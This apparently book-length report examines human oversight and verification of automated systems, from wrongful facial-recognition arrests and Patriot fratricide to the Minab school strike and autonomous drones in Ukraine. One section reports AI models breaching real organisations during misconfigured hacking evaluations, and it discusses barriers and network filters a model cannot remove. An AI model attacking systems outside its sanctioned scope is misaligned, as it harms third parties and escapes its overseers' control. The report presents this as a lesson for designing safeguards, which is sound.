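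By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. It reported that basic police work, such as checking alibis, would have cleared most of the suspects before they were arrested. The true number is unknown because police often don't disclose that they used the software.

In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up, without independent and reliable evidence. A Maryland law from the same year also requires independently obtained evidence before a match can help establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The line-up rule matters most because a rule that only required a person to confirm the match would have allowed Williams's arrest.

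People also defer to machines they are able to check, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%. A real screening system would make far fewer errors, so its users might be even less suspicious.

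### How quickly drivers take over

A person with independent information still needs time to use it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

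Liang and colleagues cite one analysis of 520 cases from published studies that gives an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from another analysis, which covers 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Manufacturers generally use trained test drivers, and these drivers were probably already watching the road.

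An average response time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one study in the review, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in twenty would need about 7 seconds or more. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers a 7-second warning, so the slowest of these drivers would only begin to steer or brake as the car reached the hazard. The study had no urgent hazard, and people respond faster to urgent ones, but they often take over poorly when rushed.

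A driver who has started to steer also needs time to complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues used studies that recommended a warning time to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further margin of 6 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels about 260 metres in those 8.65 seconds. The driver in the earlier fog example had at most 3.3 seconds. A much longer warning may not help, because drivers can mistake an early warning for a false alarm.

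Drivers in experiments may also be better prepared to take over than drivers on the road, since someone commuting in an automated car might go months without a takeover request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant completed nine simulator trials, doing a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. A takeover request came within 30 to 60 seconds, when the car was 7 seconds from a collision ahead. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, with a countdown on the display.

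The system may also issue no takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that in cars with Level 2 automation, where the driver must supervise throughout, drivers often take over without one. If the degradation monitor misses the fog, the driver has to notice it unaided, and a fast average response to an alarm is weak evidence of how well drivers do that.

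### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft's automation, which did not use machine learning, disconnected the autopilot, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet while the captain rested. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people aboard.

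According to the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent but did not show this to the pilots. The fault display showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of some protections against dangerous manoeuvres. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think that the main danger was flying too fast.

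The pilots noticed the bad speed readings about ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The startled pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and kept doing so. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly safely.

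A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings once the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. This could easily have convinced him that he was making things worse.

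The pilots had full authority and working controls, but they didn't know what was wrong and had almost no time. Their training didn't match the problem either. They had rehearsed unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the exercise was set shortly after take-off and produced no fault messages. They had no in-flight training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude.

Other crews had survived similar failures. Air France pilots reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline found six more in its records after the accident. None of the known cases involved a large departure from the flight path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators believed that the emergency procedure controlled the risk. But BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to use it. An organisation that relies on a human fallback therefore needs to check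 whether people take the actions its safety case depends on, as well as whether they survive.

### The Army's review of its Patriot crews

After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that this question prompted a review by the US Army Research Laboratory. Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the review.

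*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that 18% of Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for considering people when it designs equipment.) That is two of the eleven engagements by US units, not 18% of the friendly aircraft that Patriots tracked. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 52%.

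Over 25 years, the Army had automated Patriot until its crews were mainly supervising it. The designers paid little attention to which tasks remained for the crews, or whether people could perform them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The Army assumed that the crews would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could.

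The Army's air-defence culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Their training relied on rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley cautions against blaming the crews too much, since they had largely done what the Army taught them. They also had very little time to decide. Hawley says the crew in the Tornado case had under 10 seconds, although the British inquiry put it at about a minute.

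The laboratory recommended that the Army redesign the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the system, make the final decision to fire. It also recommended developing more expert crews. The Defense Science Board similarly called for training with confusing scenarios and surprises that crews aren't told about in advance.

A hastily added human check had already failed during the war. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 incident, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. According to Central Command's summary, the order was to fire. If Hawley is right, the officer had the authority to prevent the launch but didn't realise, or had forgotten,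 what his order would do.

In a test of upgraded software after the review, crews again attacked friendly aircraft, and Army evaluators concluded that the upgrade required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. By 2017 the Army had added oversight of firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the system's identifications, but it had not made training much longer. Hawley had come to doubt that training could make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous system. He still accepts high automation for some tasks, such as stopping a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that tried to control every shot.

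### Where supervision works

Waymo's early road tests provide some of the best evidence that supervision can prevent accidents. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers about 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and predicted another 29. By those figures, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%.

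The operators prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles, according to the manufacturer's own simulation, which has to assume how other road users would have reacted. The result shows that people can be useful supervisors even when they are rarely needed. It doesn't measure how often operators made up for poor sensing, because mistakes by other road users contributed to nearly all the events.

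These operators could see the road through the windscreen, which gave them independent information that the contractor in Detroit lacked. Unlike the Patriot crews, they supervised only one vehicle and could brake as soon as something looked wrong, without first working out which sensor had failed. Braking is also familiar, whereas the Air France pilots had to use a procedure they had never practised at that height.

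These advantages are useless if the operator isn't watching. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe could also see the road and brake, but US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the investigators criticised the company for not monitoring its operators properly.

A supervisor also has to be better than the machine at some part of the task. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. These results support giving supervisors the cases where they have an advantage, instead of asking them to approve everything.

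Too much work can cancel out that advantage. Suppose a remote operator supervises ten delivery robots and looks at each video feed for 3 seconds in turn, so each robot gets one look every 30 seconds. If a hazard is visible for 5 seconds, the operator has a (3 + 5)/30, or 27%, chance of seeing any of it. With two robots, the operator would see every such hazard, though sometimes with only 2 seconds left to act. A company that assigns more robots to each operator therefore has to remeasure how many hazards its operators catch.

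### Questions to ask about a human in the loop

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. An assessor should take the same view of any deployment whose owner can't answer these questions with evidence:

- What can the supervisor see or find out that the system can't? A second look at the same camera image or database record is weak verification.
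- How will they know that something is wrong if the system gives no alarm?
- How much time will they have, and how long do the slowest 5% of supervisors take to regain control?
- When the system hands over, does it show which readings it has rejected and which the supervisor can still use?
- Can the supervisor stop the action without asking anyone, and what does the system do if they don't respond?
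- Have they practised this failure without knowing that it was coming, and in the conditions that are likely to cause it?
- How many systems or decisions does each supervisor handle in the busiest hour, and how long can they go with nothing to do?
- How often do they overrule the system, and are they usually right? If they almost never do, the owner should insert some known errors and count how many they catch.

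## Checking targets, records and settings before an irreversible action

A system can recognise an object correctly and still be wrong to act on it. Verification is a separate step in which the system or a person checks what the system believes against separate or more recent evidence before acting. It matters most when nobody can undo the action, as with a missile launch or the deletion of a database that has no backup. It is still needed when a human supervisor reads the same old record as the machine.

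The check has to establish whether the record about the object is still current, whether the channel that would identify it as friendly is working, and whether the system is where its operators said it was, for instance on a test network and not a live one.

A better sensor doesn't reduce the chance that a record is out of date. Suppose a targeting system assigns a 99% probability that the building in its camera image is building 14 in a database, which lists building 14 as a barracks. If there is an 18% chance that the building has changed use since someone made that entry, the chance that the weapon is aimed at a barracks is 0.99 × 0.82, or about 81%, and a perfect camera would raise it only to 82%.

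### How long a record stays good

Suppose 2% of the buildings on a target list change use each year. The chance that an entry is still right after t years is 0.98^t, which is 82% after ten years. Of 1,000 entries that old, about 180 would be wrong.

To set an expiry date, planners can work backwards from the error they will accept. When the chance of a change is small, it is roughly the yearly rate of change multiplied by the record's age, so

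maximum age = acceptable chance of a change / rate of change

If 2% of buildings change use each year, a commander who will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that a building has changed use needs an entry no more than about 18 days old. Suppose that a live service starts to depend on a given database about once every 100 days. At the same tolerance, a software agent should refuse to delete the database if it last checked for dependencies more than 2.4 hours ago.

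These rates are invented, but an organisation can estimate its own from how often past rechecks found a change. It should also record when somebody last checked the fact against the world. The date of the last edit can be misleading, because a clerk may correct the spelling of a place name without looking at the place.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The school was on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site had once been part of the base.

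The change was easy to see from above. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate school entrance. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

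Counts of the dead differ. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children, and the Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which matched some of the names on lists of victims with those on body bags and coffins. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count. The number of missiles is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports two, while Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* reports three.

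The reported cause is an outdated label for the site. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told CNN that US Central Command built the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. The Decoder reports that the military reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, and that the imagery it used was seven years old. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrance and the painted walls were already there, so it was recent enough to show a school. The label was older than the imagery, and newer images would have helped only if somebody had compared them with the label.

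Aydogan, Straight Arrow News and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) all report that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data, but they relay one CNN report of 7 July and so count as a single source. CNN cited three unnamed people, who said the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old entries and that commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the motive was "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

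Later that month, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun its usual full review of the intelligence by early July. A US official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Members of Congress said the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. By mid-October the Pentagon had published nothing, and its leaders intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

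A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in findings published on 17 September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that the failure to update and confirm the intelligence was more than negligence, because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission also said that the United States had relied on unconfirmed intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the anonymous American accounts did not mention. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

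Just Security, relying on the preliminary inquiry, was more cautious about criminal guilt. It argued that a failure to verify can break the law of war without being a war crime under the International Criminal Court's statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge. It thought commanders were unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them of the wrong label. The alerts CNN described apparently warned that entries were old, not that this building was a school. A record of what each alert said and who dismissed it would help settle whether commanders were liable.

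### What is known about AI's part in the strike

The US military used Maven Smart System in the war. This Palantir software combines more than 150 data feeds and helps officers choose and manage targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab site went into Maven with its old military label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes, and that some staff relied too much on its AI.

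Some of those staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials couldn't say why. Apparently nobody had checked that assumption. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

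The wrong label came from an intelligence database, and no published finding shows that an AI model examined the building and mistook it for a base. Just Security notes that officials had called an AI error unlikely, although investigators were still considering one. It also warns that software can make an old label look more reliable by presenting it as fresh analysis. The anonymous accounts support that weaker criticism, but without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell how much the software mattered.

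Extra reviewers might not have helped either, if they had started from the same label. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who relied on the agency's classification would not have found the mistake. A civilian-harm team might have found it, because its work includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings. Central Command had cut that team from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the site. Its review wasn't mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts.

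### The USS Gettysburg and its own aircraft

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea. One hit its target just after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second fighter. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it. People made these decisions using older automation, and the published accounts mention no machine learning.

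According to Air Force Times' summary of the Navy's investigation, two systems could have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly: IFF and Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share what they detect. Link 16 had been deteriorating for weeks, with regular outages, and that evening it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The strike group knew of repeated IFF faults and had done little about them. The ship fired the missiles at about 11:25 p.m., more than two hours after the link came back.

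The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Commanders had reassigned some jets that evening to defend against incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as aircraft returned. The ship's systems showed the two fighters as "unknown", and someone had labelled at least one of them an anti-ship missile. The investigators identified an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

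That belief changed how strongly a missing reply pointed to a threat. In the Patriot example, 5% of friendly transponders failed to reply, so a missing reply multiplied the odds of a threat by 20. If faults on either end raise the failure rate to 50%, a missing reply multiplies the odds by only 2, and if the equipment is down, it is no evidence of a threat. A crew that assumes 5% when the true rate is 50% overstates the evidence tenfold.

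A ship can measure the rate by sending queries to aircraft it has already identified in some other way, such as jets that have just taken off from a nearby carrier. If only 10 of 20 reply, the crew knows before any emergency that a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The ship can also ask the carrier which aircraft are still flying by voice radio, which depends on neither Link 16 nor IFF. The strike group did receive a voice call that night saying "Stop shooting at us," but its battle watch captain then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

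The investigation also blamed human and organisational failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. Someone looking at each fault separately might reasonably have let the ship sail, but the faults were more dangerous together because when one identification system failed, the crew had to fall back on another that was also unreliable.

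On 1 March 2026, US time, three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait in another friendly-fire incident. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The statement doesn't name the weapon or explain the mistake, which it says investigators are examining. Anonymous accounts of who fired and why can't replace their findings, so the case is not yet evidence about IFF or any other identification system.

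### Two kinds of sensor before a nuclear response

During the Cold War, the United States designed its system for detecting nuclear attack to check warnings against a second source. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later, once it has risen above their horizon. Officers look for confirmation from both before treating a warning as a real attack. Sunlight can cause a false alarm in a heat sensor, and a flock of birds or a rising moon can cause one in a radar, but none of these would cause a false alarm in both.

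An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose two kinds of sensor each give one false warning a year, lasting ten minutes. If the warnings are independent, they overlap only when one starts within ten minutes before or after the other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600. Both would therefore be wrong at the same time about once in 26,000 years.

Checking one warning against another only works if the warnings stay independent until they reach the people who read them. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live system, and the same false attack appeared at other command posts. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellites and radars,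 which showed no missiles. The sensors had been right, and the fault was in the computers that combined their reports. A person confirming an alarm should therefore go back to the sensors, because two displays fed by one computer can both be wrong. The military later built a separate testing site so that exercises would not run on the live computers.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more, probably because of sunlight reflecting from high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm before ground radar could show whether missiles were coming. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. He was right, but requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack is a stronger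 safeguard than relying on one officer's scepticism.

Waiting for confirmation leaves less time to respond. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and radar confirmation may come only after much of that time has passed. A missile from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. The two superpowers accepted this pressure partly because some of their weapons, such as those on submarines, could survive a first strike. A commander who can still respond after being hit has less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning.

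### When a test reaches real systems

In 1979 exercise data reached a live system, but a software agent in an exercise can also reach live systems. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models were involved and that a malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems.

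In a hacking evaluation, testers ask a model to break into machines they have set up for the purpose. The task assumes that every machine the model can reach belongs to the exercise. If the configuration leaves a route to the internet, the model can follow its instructions exactly and still attack a machine that belongs to someone outside the exercise.

If a model attacks a real company because it mistakenly classifies the company as part of a closed exercise, a reliable way to check might lead it to stop. A model that attacks despite evidence that the company is real needs a barrier it can't remove. Testers may not know in advance which problem they face, so they should build the barrier either way.

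Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause prevents further harm while engineers work, but they still need to check the scope of each test when testing restarts.

The strongest check is a network filter outside the model's control that allows connections only to listed machines. Before each run and after every configuration change, testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the test and confirm that the attempt fails. They can also put a secret marker on every practice machine and have the attack tools refuse to run where the marker is missing. This protects a real company even if the filter fails, as long as the tools check for the marker first and the model can't bypass them.

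An agent that manages databases needs similar protection. The word "test" in a database's name is weak evidence that no live service uses it, because someone may have copied the name or pointed a live service at the test copy. A log of which services connected in the past hour is better evidence, particularly if another team keeps it.

### A procedure for checking before acting

An organisation can turn these lessons into a fixed sequence for any action it can't undo.

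1. List the facts that would make the action wrong if they were false. For each, record who last confirmed it, when and how, and give it an expiry date.
2. Confirm each important fact with a source independent of the first. Trace both back to their origins, since two databases may have copied the same entry.
3. Test each identity channel on something whose identity is already known.
4. Confirm the system's location or network by a means other than the settings its operators gave it.
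5. Block the action if any check is missing, out of date or failed. A warning that someone can click away is not a block.
6. Let only a named person override the block, for one action at a time, with a written reason. Log which check was missing and what the person knew.
7. Check again at the last moment when the action can still be stopped, and before repeating it.

The law of war already contains a version of the fifth step. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out not to be. If there is doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, the attacker must presume it is civilian. The last step applies to Minab too. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the school between the first missile and the later ones, because staff had reportedly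 moved surviving children to a prayer room that the second missile then hit.

The table applies the procedure to three decisions. Its time limits are only examples.

| Fact to confirm | Expires after | Independent source | If the check is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building is still a barracks | 18 days | A recent image that an analyst compares with the label | Remove the building from the list |
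| IFF would show that an aircraft is friendly | 1 hour | Replies from aircraft already known to be friendly | Treat silence as no evidence |
| No live service uses the database | 2.4 hours | Another team's log of connections | Refuse to delete it |

Step 5 needs an exception for a ship under attack, because holding fire is also irreversible if a missile is about to hit. In that case, if the IFF check is missing, the crew should give the object's silence no weight and decide on the other evidence, such as its speed, height and course. The exception should be narrow and written in advance, or crews will use it whenever they are in a hurry.

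### What checking costs

Verification takes time, and some targets will escape while it happens. Let q be the chance that the fact is wrong, k the chance that the check would reveal this, C_W the harm from a wrong action, and C_D the cost of the delay, including lost opportunities. The check is worth making when

q·k·C_W > C_D

Suppose destroying a real target has a value of 1, hitting the wrong building has a value of −50, and the check catches nine errors in ten. If a ten-year-old entry has an 18% chance of being wrong, the expected value of checking it is 0.18 × 0.9 × 50, or 8.1. That is more than the target is worth, so the attacker should check even if waiting means losing the target. If someone confirmed the entry yesterday, the chance of error is about 0.005% and the check is worth only about 0.002. Requiring the same check for both entries would mostly waste effort on the fresh one.

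The harm from delay also depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour, while a building will still be there tomorrow. American planners had reasons to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a building's occupants can leave once a war has begun. But planners can check fixed targets before a war starts. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing a label with a recent image takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 analysts.

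The military reportedly checks mobile and higher-threat targets first, which makes sense if the main worry is missing a weapon that could hit back. But this order puts a school on an old base near the end of the queue, so planners also need to rank targets by the harm done if the label is wrong. A computer could start that ranking by comparing the target list with public maps, which are independent of the military database. According to Just Security, the Minab school was visible in open-source mapping data. Public maps also contain errors, so an analyst should review any target where they show a civilian site, and a target shouldn't be cleared just because they show none.

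Crews can also do much of the slow work in advance. An anti-ship missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, which leaves no time to investigate a faulty IFF set. Crews run the hourly test before the missile appears, so it takes no time during the attack. Similarly, an agent can gather evidence about a database while it prepares a deletion, then repeat only the check for new connections just before it acts.

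People start overriding a block routinely when it stops too many actions that would have been fine. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 entries on a target list carry a warning to re-verify, and 30 of those 600 are wrong. Someone who overrides a warning will be right 95% of the time, and after a few dozen overrides may treat the warning as a formality. Overriding all 600 would still mean attacking 30 wrong buildings. A louder warning won't change these numbers. The organisation has to update the entries, or shorten the list until its analysts can keep it current.

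The override log shows how often people override checks. If they override 2 in 1,000, a supervisor can read the explanation for each. If they override 600, the supervisor should stop approving actions of that kind and find out why the checks are missing. The decision to stop should be made by someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

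## Weapons that recognise and attack targets after the operator's link is lost

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between attack drones and their pilots, and both have responded by installing software that lets a drone finish its attack alone. Once the link is lost, nobody can stop the attack or correct the drone if it follows the wrong object or the situation changes, so the last human check has to happen earlier than it would without jamming.

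### Why jamming moves perception onto the drone

Many of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers through live video. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that cut the signal within about 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

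Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through its final approach. The pilot marks a target in the video while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera image and steers towards it. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module with a camera and a computer board for about $50 to $100.

Suppose a drone flies at 25 m/s towards a vehicle whose jammer reaches 300 metres. It will fly its last 12 seconds without a link. If the video lags by 3 seconds and the pilot needs 4 seconds to examine and mark the vehicle, the camera must show it clearly from at least 300 + 25 × 7 = 475 metres. If the camera shows it clearly only at 300 metres, the drone loses its link before the pilot can mark the vehicle. A camera that shows it clearly at 1 kilometre gives the pilot another 21 seconds to decide.

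Some drones keep the operator's link by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. The pilot can watch the target and change course until impact. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Russian forces used these drones effectively from mid-2024, while machine vision was still immature.

### Tracking, finding and choosing

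People call a drone "autonomous" whether it tracks a target its operator chose, searches for any target of a given type, or chooses which of several possible targets to attack.

Ukraine and Russia now both use tracking routinely. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026 and that a human still decides on each strike. (Brave1 is the government's defence-technology programme.) The ministry gives no starting number, so the number of strikes is unknown. An analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says that Russian drones work similarly, with the operator choosing the target and the drone pursuing it.

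Some Ukrainian interceptors also track targets in the air. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a combat trial in which an operator selected a Russian Shahed attack drone with one click. The interceptor flew towards it, then recognised it and homed in by itself.

Automated search for a type of target is partly in use. Recognition software already points out possible vehicles to pilots. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that operators can upload a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without a communication link. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert described a drone that searches for its target on its own after the operator has guided it to the area. It is unclear how often either army attacks this way.

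The evidence that drones choose among targets is much weaker. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert reported a Russian drone that selects targets and strikes without an operator's approval, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a similar claim about some Russian designs after an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She says the drones in that attack had autonomous guidance, but this doesn't establish that they chose their own targets. Early in 2026, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot.

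Video is rarely enough to confirm or refute such claims. A box around a vehicle on a pilot's screen may mean that software is steering the drone, or only that it is highlighting the vehicle.

### How well the guidance works

Early drones with target recognition performed badly. Russia and Ukraine both advertised them in the autumn of 2023, but Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, an article from early 2024, found no measurable effect after more than four months at the front. One analyst noticed that the words "target locked" had vanished from published videos of Russia's Lancet drone, and concluded that its makers had withdrawn the feature. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. The technology has improved since, but the Lancet's error is still worth testing for.

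The more recent figures vary widely, and most come from people with an interest in the result.

| Stated performance | Source | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition range has grown from 300 m to about 1 km in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions | CSIS, from interviews | Makers and military officials supplied the information |
| One module locks on from 1 km and flies up to 3 km without control | ZIR System, in the CSIS study | The maker's own claim |
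| FPV cameras can't recognise targets at 500 m | A Ukrainian manufacturer, in the Institute for the Study of War's report | One company's view in May 2025 |
| Terminal guidance raises hits from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews | The two rates may not count the same missions |
| Six of seven makers hit a moving vehicle at least twice in three attempts | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | A test range, with very few attempts |

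The benefit of terminal guidance depends heavily on the hit rate without it. Kirichenko (2025), a research fellow writing for the US Army War College, says, without giving a source, that AI raised accuracy from 30–50% to about 80%. CSIS puts the success rate at 30–50% for highly skilled pilots and 10–15% for most FPV missions. Terminal guidance might therefore help a novice far more than an expert. Raising the hit rate from 10% to 80% would cut the average number of drones needed for a hit from 10 to 1.25, while raising it from 50% to 80% would cut that number only from 2 to 1.25.

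The rates may also have different denominators. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 fail before locking on, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The maker can report a 75% hit rate for drones that locked on, but only 45% of launches succeeded. Comparing that 75% with the share of all unguided launches that hit would exaggerate the benefit of guidance. Pilots may also save guided drones for large, clearly visible targets, which are easier to hit even without guidance.

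The ministry's 2026 trial had the advantage of using the same scenario for every maker. Each drone flew 2 kilometres, acquired a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and attacked with the pilot's hands off the controls. But a module that hits 50% of the time would have a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time a 90% chance. Six passes suggest that the modules work on a test range but don't show whether they hit 65% or 85% of the time.

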